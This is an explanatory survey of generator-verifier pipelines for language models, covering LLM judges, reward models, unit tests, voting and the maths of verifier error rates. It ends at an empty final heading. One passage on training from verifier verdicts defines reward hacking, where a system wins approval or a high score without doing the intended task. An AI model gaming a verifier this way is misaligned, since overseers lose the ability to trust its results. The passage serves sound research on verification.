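# Generator-verifier pipelines for language models, from one judge to teams of agents

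## What a generator-verifier pipeline is

In a generator-verifier pipeline, one language model call, the generator, proposes answers, and something else, the verifier, decides which to keep. Each output of the generator, whether an answer, a proof, a program or an action, is a candidate until the verifier has judged it. The verifier can be a second model call, an ordinary program or a person, and it may accept a candidate, reject it or score it. Some pipelines generate a very large number of candidates. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs for one coding problem and then filtered them.

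Factoring illustrates the division of labour between generator and verifier. If you look for the two primes that multiply to 28,907 by trying primes in order, you need thirty-three divisions to reach 137. If someone hands you the candidate 137 × 211, you can check it with one multiplication. *Networks of Networks* (2024) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on both tasks. The model correctly factored products of two three-digit primes 3.7% of the time, but it correctly judged whether a proposed factorisation was right about 90% of the time. A generator-verifier pipeline is an attempt to make up for weak generation with better verification.

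### Why checking can be easier than finding

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether a computer can also always find those solutions in polynomial time, which is called the P versus NP question.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) draws the link to pipelines by noting that any verifier gives you a generator, since you can propose candidates and test each one, and that the gap between the two is the computation this search takes. Nobody knows how much computation it has to take. One well-known guess, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the hardest cases of a standard logic puzzle called satisfiability require exponential time. Cook (2026) reported in October 2026 that this guess is false, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.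 The larger question of whether P equals NP is still open, because refuting the hypothesis would not establish that they are equal, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* when OpenAI announced its disproof.

The theory is about algorithms, and it is far from clear what algorithm a language model follows when it factors a number or checks a factorisation. So the gap between the difficulty of generating and checking has to be measured for each task, and it varies widely. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives several examples. Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a second to propose but years to test. On some tasks, checking cannot help at all. In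 *Networks of Networks*, models guessed a secret number and a judge picked among the guesses. The judge added nothing, because a guess contains no evidence of whether it is right.

Checking an answer to a factual question is not obviously easier than producing one. If you don't know the capital of a country, you may be no better at confirming someone else's answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with recall. Their explanation is that confirming a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. *Networks of Networks* reports a similar pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Adding a judge raised accuracy by more than eight percentage points in abstract algebra and formal logic and by 0.2 in world religions, but lowered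 it in high-school geography.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. With too little training data they could do neither, and with plenty most could do both. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap between recognition and recall on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. However, when the researchers retrained their open models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. So checking can help with facts a model can recognise but not reliably recall, though whoever builds the pipeline will rarely know in advance which facts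 those are.

### Kinds of verifier

A verifier can only catch errors that show up in the material it examines, and here the kinds in use differ widely.

Tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An answer key does the same job for a maths question with a single numerical answer. Both make checking very little work, which is why Wei recommends preparing them in advance. However, a program will pass if it fails only on inputs that nobody chose. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also points out that writing the tests is itself a generating task, because setting out from scratch everything that should count as acceptable is harder than judging one candidate against a standard. A model may therefore write a bad test suite even if it checks candidates well against a good one.

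A proof checker is a program that checks every inference of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best-known example. A proof checker is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that violates the stated requirement. However, the stated requirement may not match the intended one. Popular AI notes that even when a proof is machine-checked, people still have to check what the formal statement says.

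A reward model is trained to give candidates a numerical score. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Both base their scores on the candidate's text and on patterns learned in training. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is true.

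An LLM judge is a language model that receives the problem, the candidate and often some criteria in a prompt, and returns a verdict. Most judges now write out their reasoning before giving the verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) states that verifiers of this kind generalise better than models that output only a score, and the written reasons let a person see why a candidate failed. The judge usually has no answer key. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers they tested on olympiad mathematics marked nearly every step correct.

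In voting, no model reads the samples. A program collects their final answers and returns the most common one. Google's Gemini used a version of this on MMLU, with 32 samples and a fallback to a single direct answer if too few of them agreed. Voting measures only agreement, so it works only if the model is already likely to produce the right answer. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) observes that models are often unlikely to do so on hard problems.

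A tool-using agent is a language model that can run code, search the web or open files before it gives its verdict, so it can use evidence that is not in the candidate's text. This is useful for questions like those in the benchmark BrowseComp, which can take hundreds of web pages to answer, but an agent that is given a proposed answer can search directly for whether it fits the question.

Human experts can use all of the above and also notice when the question itself is wrong, but they are slow. To build Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 200 model-written solutions step by step, which took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

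### Measuring the two halves

A generator's solve rate is the probability that one candidate for a given task is correct. Its coverage is the probability that at least one of several candidates is correct. With a solve rate of 10% and ten independent candidates, coverage is about 65%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys* that when tests or proof checkers can automatically identify a correct candidate, higher coverage directly improves performance. Without such automatic checks, the pipeline may generate a correct candidate but fail to select it.

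Two more numbers describe the verifier. The true-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the false-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For GPT 5.4 on those basketball scores, they are 80% and 12%. Both rates also depend on the problem and the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 models as both generators and verifiers. It found that verifiers recognise correct answers less often on hard problems and more often miss errors made by strong generators, the two cases where people most want the pipeline to work.

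Precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, depends on both the generator and the verifier. If half of a hundred candidates are right, a verifier with the basketball rates accepts 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones, for a precision of 87%. If only five are right, the same verifier accepts 4 right ones and about 11 wrong ones, and precision falls to roughly a quarter.

### Four control flows

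The simplest arrangement is best-of-N. *FUSE* (2026) defines it as drawing N candidates independently and using the verifier's scores to select one to return. The system can draw the candidates in parallel, and it always returns one, even when all N are bad.

Resampling draws one candidate at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. Lu and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts, the share of correct results converges to the verifier's precision, and more sampling cannot raise it beyond that. Real systems limit the number of attempts, and the system in their study kept the tenth candidate if the verifier had accepted none.

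In revision, the verifier returns comments along with its verdict, and the generator rewrites the candidate. This can save a lot of work, because the generator can keep the good parts of a nearly correct proof. But if the verifier reports an error that isn't there, the generator can spoil a correct answer. *Networks of Networks* describes an experiment by Stechly and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its accuracy fell when it criticised its own attempts.

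The last arrangement uses the verifier's verdicts to train the generator, so that candidates like the accepted ones become more likely. The generator keeps the improvement even when the verifier is no longer used. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a candidate earns a reward if its final answer matches a known one. *FUSE* mentions looser forms, in which an imperfect model scores candidates against a rubric or selects synthetic training data. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. But training also rewards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. When a system wins approval or a high score without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

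### The grade-school maths verifiers of 2021

In 2020, Nichols and colleagues used a trained model to rank many samples for collaborative storytelling. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI established the method for reasoning in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They attributed large models' failures at school arithmetic to the models' inability to correct their own mistakes while writing out a solution, so that one early mistake ruins the rest. Making the model bigger looked impractical. They extrapolated that fine-tuning alone (further training on worked solutions) would need a model with 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of their problems, more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3.

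The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. People wrote the problems, and other workers solved them again as a check. After a round of repairs, the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of a sample.

The researchers first fine-tuned a generator on the worked solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its samples too similar and coverage dropped. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. Finally, they trained a second model on those labels to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that a solution is correct. To answer a test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest.

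With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. According to the paper, the gain was about the same as that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, a hundred attempts by the small model take more computing than one by the large model. With little training data, the verifiers gave no benefit.

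Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than following the argument. Results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, apparently because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The labels depended only on final answers, so solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning went into the training data as correct.

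*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a progression from outcome reward models to process reward models to verifiers that write out their judgement as text, and applies such judgement to long records of agents using tools, running code or controlling robots. Generators now also do much of the checking themselves. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own solutions, perhaps because they had already done that checking, though the same experiments also found that verifiers tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own. The labelling shortcut of 2021 does not work for proofs, which have no short final answer to compare with a key, so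 a person or a program has to judge the steps.

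## One judge and ten generators

The factoring figures in the previous section come from *Networks of Networks*, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the company Foundry published in July 2024. Their system is simple enough that you can calculate its expected performance by hand.

K separate model calls receive the same question, and each returns an answer with an explanation of why it is right. A program shuffles these K candidates and shows them one at a time to a judge, which is another language model call. The judge replies 1 if it finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. The system stops at the first 1 and returns that answer. If the judge rejects all K candidates, the system returns one of them at random. The judge never compares two candidates, and its reply doesn't indicate how confident it is.

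### The success formula

Take a single question with one correct answer, and write p for the solve rate, t for the judge's true-accept rate and f for its false-accept rate. The paper borrows its names for these from complexity theory, where t is the completeness of the judge and 1 − f is its soundness. The chance that the judge accepts any given candidate is

a = tp + f(1 − p)

For the system to return a correct answer from position j, the judge has to reject the j − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − a)<sup>j−1</sup>, and then meet a correct candidate and accept it, which has probability tp. Adding this up over all K positions gives

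P(the judge accepts a correct answer) = (tp / a) × (1 − (1 − a)<sup>K</sup>)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same expression for a system that judges every candidate and submits a random one from those that pass. So stopping at the first acceptance does not reduce accuracy, and saves some judge calls.

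The system can also be right when the judge rejects all K candidates and it picks one of them at random. This adds (1 − a)<sup>K−1</sup>(1 − t)p to the success rate. The paper instead gives a term that treats the pick as a blind guess among all possible answers, which can't be right for the algorithm it describes. When K = 1, the system has to return its only candidate, so its success rate must be exactly p, but using the paper's term gives a different value. For factoring, the difference is negligible.

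As K grows, the judge eventually accepts something, and the success rate approaches the precision ceiling, tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). More sampling brings the system closer to this ceiling but never past it, because every extra candidate is also another chance to accept a wrong answer.

Subtracting p from the ceiling gives the most that the judge can add to a single call:

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / a

This is positive exactly when t is greater than f, provided the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The paper proves this for very large K, but with the corrected fallback term it holds for every K of 2 or more.

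The paper also describes the idea more loosely as verification being easier than generation, which it formalises as t > p. This is a different condition, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for the judge to help. A judge that accepts everything has t = 1, which exceeds any solve rate below 1, but it adds nothing. A very strict judge that accepts 5% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones would lift a generator with a solve rate of 30% to a ceiling of 68%, even though t is far below p. The gain shrinks to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1, whereas the paper suggests that it simply grows with difficulty.

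All of this assumes that the K candidates are independent draws with the same solve rate. The researchers concede that this isn't strictly true, but report that it works well enough when the calls sample from one model at a high temperature (a setting that makes outputs more varied) with separate random seeds. The formula applies to one question at a time, so a benchmark score is an average over questions. Because this matters when difficulty varies, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) extended the same judge to a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

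### Verification multiplies the odds

The ceiling is easier to think about as odds. Among the candidates that pass, the ratio of correct to wrong is tp to f(1 − p), so

odds after acceptance = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, whatever those odds were before. This is Bayes' rule, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of multi-call systems on it. If t/f is 1, the judge's verdict carries no information. If t/f is below 1, the judge does harm, but reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

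The odds form also shows the effect of a second judge. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, and the system requires both to accept, the odds are multiplied by t/f twice. Suppose each judge has t = 0.97 and f = 0.1, a ratio of 9.7, and the generator is right 3.7% of the time. One judge raises the precision to 27%, two to 78%, and four to more than 99%. Extra judges usually add less than this, because different language models often wrongly accept the same answers.

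A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to its value. Suppose a stricter judge than the one above accepts only half of correct answers but just 1% of wrong ones. On an even mix of right and wrong candidates, it gives the correct verdict about 75% of the time, against about 94% for the lenient judge. But its ratio is 50, so with the same generator its ceiling is 66% instead of 27%. The strict judge needs many candidates before it accepts one, so with ten candidates the lenient judge is still slightly ahead, at 21% to 18%.

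So a test with a few candidates can pick the wrong judge for a system that will use hundreds. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove a general version of this for verifiers that return a score. The system's builder chooses a cut-off score, and raising it lowers both t and f while requiring more candidates per accepted answer. How fast accuracy improves at first depends on how the verifier behaves at lenient cut-offs, and its final level depends on behaviour at strict ones, so you can infer very little about one from the other. Even for well-behaved verifiers, the same early results could usually be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy. On one grade-school maths question with a small Qwen3 generator, they found verifiers that performed alike with little computing but diverged with more.

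### The factoring test

GPT-4o solved 3.7% of the problems with a single call. As a judge, it was 90.1% accurate, with t = 0.97 and f = 0.1. The full system, with ten generator calls and the judge, solved 36.6%. The paper says this almost exactly matches the probability that at least one of the ten calls finds the factors.

The measured 36.6% doesn't match the formula. With those rates, the judge would accept about 13.2% of candidates, made up of 3.6% that are right and 9.6% that are wrong. That puts the ceiling at about 27%, and with only ten candidates the formula predicts 20.6%. Coverage is 1 − 0.963<sup>10</sup>, or 31.4%. The measured result is higher than all three. Exceeding coverage is the hardest to explain, because the system can only return an answer that one of its generators proposed, so even a perfect judge could not have got past 31.4%.

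The researchers used 10,000 generated examples, so the standard error on the measured figure is about half a percentage point, and chance is not a plausible explanation. Differences in difficulty between the numbers don't explain it either, since they lower coverage for a given average solve rate. The table mistakenly gives the gain as 29.9 points, although 36.6 minus 3.7 is 32.9. But even a gain of 29.9 would put the system at 33.6%, which is still too high.

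The most likely explanation is that the ten generators inside the system had a higher solve rate than the single call. The prompts may have differed, or the numbers to be factored may have, since the paper refers to both three-digit primes and "up-to-3 digit factorization", which could include easier cases. Reaching 36.6% would require a solve rate of about 4.5% with a perfect judge, or about 7.5% with the judge's reported error rates, which is twice the published figure. Going from 7.5% to 36.6% would still be a large improvement, so the experiment remains decent evidence that the judge helped, but not that the formula predicts how much.

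It is best to measure p, t and f on the candidates that the finished system will produce, with the same prompts and the same kind of problem. The judge's rates are especially easy to get wrong if measured on other candidates. Zhou and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge maths solutions from different generators. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its acceptance could therefore at most triple the odds that a solution by the small model was correct, and could raise the odds for the stronger model by at most a fifth. A test on the small model's solutions would greatly overstate the judge's usefulness with the stronger model.

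The formula predicts the gain fairly well when the candidates are the right ones. Lu and colleagues ran nearly the same system on newer models, with up to ten attempts per problem. For each of 144 pairings of generator and verifier, they computed the expected gain, precision minus solve rate, from a single round of judging. These estimates predicted the improvement they then measured, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected if the gain is a limit that the system approaches with more attempts.

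### Exam questions

Factoring suits the method almost perfectly, so the researchers also tried MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4-Turbo and K = 3. Accuracy rose from 81.2% for a single call to 84.0%. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.2 points, so the overall gain is real, but it is modest given that the system makes at least four times as many calls. The gain also varied widely across subjects. The last column of this table gives the share of the single call's errors that the system removed.

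| Subject | One call | Three calls and a judge | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 78.56% | 86.99% | 39% |
| Abstract algebra | 72.05% | 80.81% | 31% |
| Formal logic | 68.25% | 76.98% | 27% |
| Electrical engineering | 72.64% | 78.62% | 22% |
| College chemistry | 65.67% | 66.00% | 1% |
| World religions | 86.35% | 86.55% | 1% |
| High-school geography | 93.27% | 92.93% | −5% |

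The researchers attribute the pattern to the difference between reasoning through a procedure and recalling a fact. Geography's small gain may partly reflect how little room it had to improve, since a single call already got 93% right, but world religions had twice as much room and also gained almost nothing. College chemistry fits the researchers' explanation less well. It involves plenty of calculation, and a single call got a third of the questions wrong, yet the judge barely helped. Some of the spread is probably chance, because the paper picks out the subjects with the largest and smallest gains, and a single subject can have fewer than 150 questions.

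The results on 145 electrical engineering questions show where the improvement comes from. The counts here are converted from the paper's percentages, which group the questions by how many of the three generators were right. All three were right on 88 questions, and so was the system. Two were right on 17, and the judge chose a correct answer on 16 of those. Only one was right on 18, and the judge chose the correct answer on 10, compared with an average of 6 for random choice. No generator was right on the remaining 22, and neither was the system.

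The 18 questions that only one generator answered correctly are the best evidence that the judge is useful. A majority vote would have got all 17 of the questions that two generators answered correctly, one more than the judge did. But it would have missed most of the 18, since two wrong generators that agree outvote the correct one. Even if the wrong generators never agreed, and the vote fell back on a random choice, it would get only about 6 of the 18 on average. The judge's total of 114 correct answers is therefore slightly above 111, the highest expected total for voting. Nobody solved the other 22 questions, so no method of choosing among these candidates could score above 123. A better judge could gain at most nine more questions, and any further improvement would have to come from the generators.

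### The lottery control

The researchers used the secret-number game from the previous section, which they call the lottery ticket problem, as a check because judging should be useless in it. The judge worked slightly differently than in the other experiments. It saw all the guesses, which it could use or ignore, and named its own number.

When t equals f, the formula gives a success rate of p however many guesses the system collects, so the judge does not help. Coverage still rises, since ten different guesses contain the secret number about 10% of the time, but the system returns it only about 1% of the time.

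### From one judge to a network

*Networks of Networks* takes its title from a broader proposal to treat any system of many model calls as a network whose parts either generate candidates or verify them. A designer can consider how hard generating and checking are for each part and allocate resources accordingly. When candidates rarely succeed but checking is reliable, generating more candidates makes sense. Once the system is near its ceiling, improving the verifier makes more sense. With the published factoring rates and forty candidates, doubling the number of candidates would add a tenth of a percentage point to the success rate, while halving the false-accept rate would raise it from 27% to 41%.

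The verifiers don't have to be language models either. The researchers suggest using unit tests and simulators where they are available. Factoring is an obvious case, because an ordinary program can multiply two numbers without error. Replacing GPT-4o's judgement with that multiplication would set f to zero and remove the ceiling. At the published solve rate, a pipeline with a hundred candidates would then succeed 98% of the time, compared with 27% with the language model judge.

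The same analysis extends to systems that work in stages. Aksu describes larger systems as combinations of four operations: running steps in sequence, voting, verifying, and splitting a problem into smaller ones to solve the same way. If a sequence has ten steps that must all be right, and each is right 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 60% of the time. If a judge with the factoring test's ratio of 9.7 checks every step, and the system redoes each step until the judge accepts it, each step becomes 99.5% reliable and the whole sequence about 95%, as long as the errors are independent.

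## Thousands of samples and checkers that err

The success formula describes a single question. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, and models tend to fail on the same ones, so a system can do much worse than its average solve rate suggests. Measuring the gap takes a very large number of candidates per problem. Brown and colleagues released such data in 2024, with up to 10,000 samples per problem, and found that coverage kept growing throughout that range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek coding model resolved 15.9% with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one was right for 56% of the issues, while the best system limited to one attempt resolved 43%.

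In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed these samples and several other public data sets on a laptop, without generating any new samples. Most of the samples come from Llama 3 and Gemma models of 2024, which current models far surpass, so the error rates below are not estimates for current models. The ways errors combine probably carry over, and the same patterns appear in some of the work on judges described below, which uses newer models.

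### Coverage rises while voting stalls

One of the data sets has 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting over the same answers stays near 43%. So on more than half of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote selected a wrong one.

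More samples don't help the vote much because it converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including the correct answer, but a vote over a thousand samples will almost certainly return the wrong one, which makes it less reliable than a single sample. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes coverage as limited by what the model could ever produce, and voting as limited by whether the model's most common answer is correct. Without a sound verifier, usually only the second limit matters to a user.

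Coverage also grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, coverage after ten tries would be 1 − 0.73<sup>10</sup>, or 96%. Iyengar gets 61% using each problem's measured solve rate. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, even with ten tries. Solving all of the other 84 would bring coverage to only 66%.

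Thousands of tries do solve many of the 44. A problem with a solve rate of 0.1% has a 1% chance of being solved in ten tries but is nearly certain to be solved in 10,000. On a problem with solve rate p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks exponentially. But Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a whole benchmark often follows a power law, which is much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the large number of problems with solve rates close to zero. If the density of solve rates near zero behaves like p<sup>α−1</sup>, the average failure rate shrinks like N<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 1/2, for example, each halving of the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many samples.

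### Problems that every model fails

When one model is stuck, drawing some of the samples from a different model helps less than you might expect because of shared blind spots, which are errors that several models tend to make or miss together. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the 128 problems have a correlation of 0.80, and both models solve 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

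With a perfect verifier, moving some of model A's N samples to model B raises coverage exactly when

E[(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>N</sup> log(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)] < E[(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>N</sup> log(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)]

where E is the average over problems. The factor (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>N</sup> is the chance that A fails N times in a row, so for large N the averages count almost nothing except the problems that A can't solve. B's overall score is then nearly irrelevant. A weaker model can be worth adding if it happens to solve some of those problems, and a stronger one can be useless if it doesn't.

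The same pattern appears among complete software agents. Iyengar compared 175 systems on the 500 issues of SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Twenty-six issues were not resolved by any system, and 67 were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Some of these issues may be very hard, and others may have tests that reject reasonable fixes. We can't distinguish these cases from success counts alone.

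### Asking more judges

Judges share blind spots too. In another of the data sets, eight LLM judges assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Iyengar used these verdicts to test whether judging the same answer repeatedly helps. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, and the system accepted an answer if most of the verdicts on it were positive. He compared one call per answer with nine, on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

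| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| True-accept rate | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| False-accept rate | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 candidates, +4.8 with 64 |

A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already favour. If three quarters of judges would accept a certain wrong answer, the majority of nine calls accepts it 95% of the time, compared with 5% if only a quarter would. So extra calls remove the wrong answers that a minority of judges accept but let through nearly all of those that most judges accept, which are common on MATH-500.

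Correct answers benefit from the same amplification, so a rise in false accepts doesn't settle the matter. Write t<sub>k</sub> and f<sub>k</sub> for the two rates when the system takes the majority of k calls. Extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

f<sub>k</sub> / f<sub>1</sub> > t<sub>k</sub> / t<sub>1</sub>

In the odds rule of the previous section, this means t/f falls. On MATH-500, the ratio went from 1.84 with one call to 1.79 with nine, while on GPQA it rose by more than 40%. These are averages, and the effect varies by problem. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems and raised it on 86% of the GPQA questions.

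Newer judges are not much more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main data set, each judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much information a panel of k judges contains, Kohli used the effective number of votes,

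k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and with the same correlation no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one.

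Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the researchers deliberately included items on which people disagree. But the number of effective votes was also about two on a test of choosing the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling product data for online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to 2.6 effective votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In that study, the panel still beat every individual judge.

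### Tests that pass wrong programs

Unit tests don't share a language model's blind spots, but they also miss errors. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program was correct. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program that passed was supposed to sort number words but dropped duplicates.

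For many weaker models, even unlimited sampling against the original tests could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. The gaps in the tests were concentrated in a minority of the tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and found the same pattern. The public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems, but accepted many for a few.

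If false accepts are rare, drawing a few samples is still fairly safe. Iyengar proves that with N candidates, false accepts reduce the success rate by at most N times the average false-accept rate. With a rate of 0.1% and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point. With thousands of candidates at the same rate, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is no longer useful, so the precision ceiling becomes the relevant limit.

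An accepted answer is also less likely to be correct the more attempts were rejected before it. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama-3.1-8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the first program passes, it has an 84% chance of being correct. If the tests reject it, the task is probably hard, and a second program that passes has only a 58% chance of being correct. If the second is also rejected, the chance for a third that passes is 42%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same trend in mathematics, where the share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed.

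This matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Say a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c. Another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted program would be correct with a probability above c / (1 + c). In the example, the best number of attempts is two if c is 1, one if c is 4, and zero if c is 10. None of this depends on the price of computing. In the researchers' experiments with real samples, the best number of attempts at c = 4 was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. It was much higher for some other settings, and they could not explain why models differed so much.

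### Why strong models' errors get through

The literature uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities, which move in opposite directions as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, the false-accept rate, on the same two benchmarks. On HumanEval it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it correlated almost perfectly with ability. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although it is a different finding.

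Both can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose Vicuna-7B solves 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solves 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With those false-accept rates, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues compared the written solutions of models of different abilities to see why strong models' errors pass verification. Weak models made visible slips, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there, so the result looked like a correct solution. The equivalent in code is presumably a program that handles every ordinary input but fails on an unusual one, which a short list of tests is unlikely to include.

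For verifiers that return a score, setting a separate cut-off for each generator is a partial remedy. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong MATH-500 answers from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19, but its correct answers also scored higher. When he reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, as expected by chance. The reward models were therefore scoring all of the stronger model's answers higher, not getting worse at telling right from wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no cut-off to adjust, so the only fix is to write better tests.

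Hard problems mainly lead judges to reject correct answers. One reason, Zhou and colleagues found, is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solution may be wrong. In a sample of hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. This also limits the value of a stronger judge. Verification accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%, where 50% is chance, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters.

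Verification helped most when a fairly weak generator worked on fairly easy problems. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. This suggests that a smaller generator with a good judge can replace a slightly better generator. It doesn't refute Stroebl and colleagues, whose weak models were much further behind the strong ones.

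Error rates depend on difficulty, so predictions based on average rates are misleading. Iyengar used the judges' average rates to predict the gain from nine judge calls on GPQA with 64 candidates. He predicted 10 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. His prediction was 4.6 when he used the rates measured on each question of a small sample.

### Cut-offs and top scores

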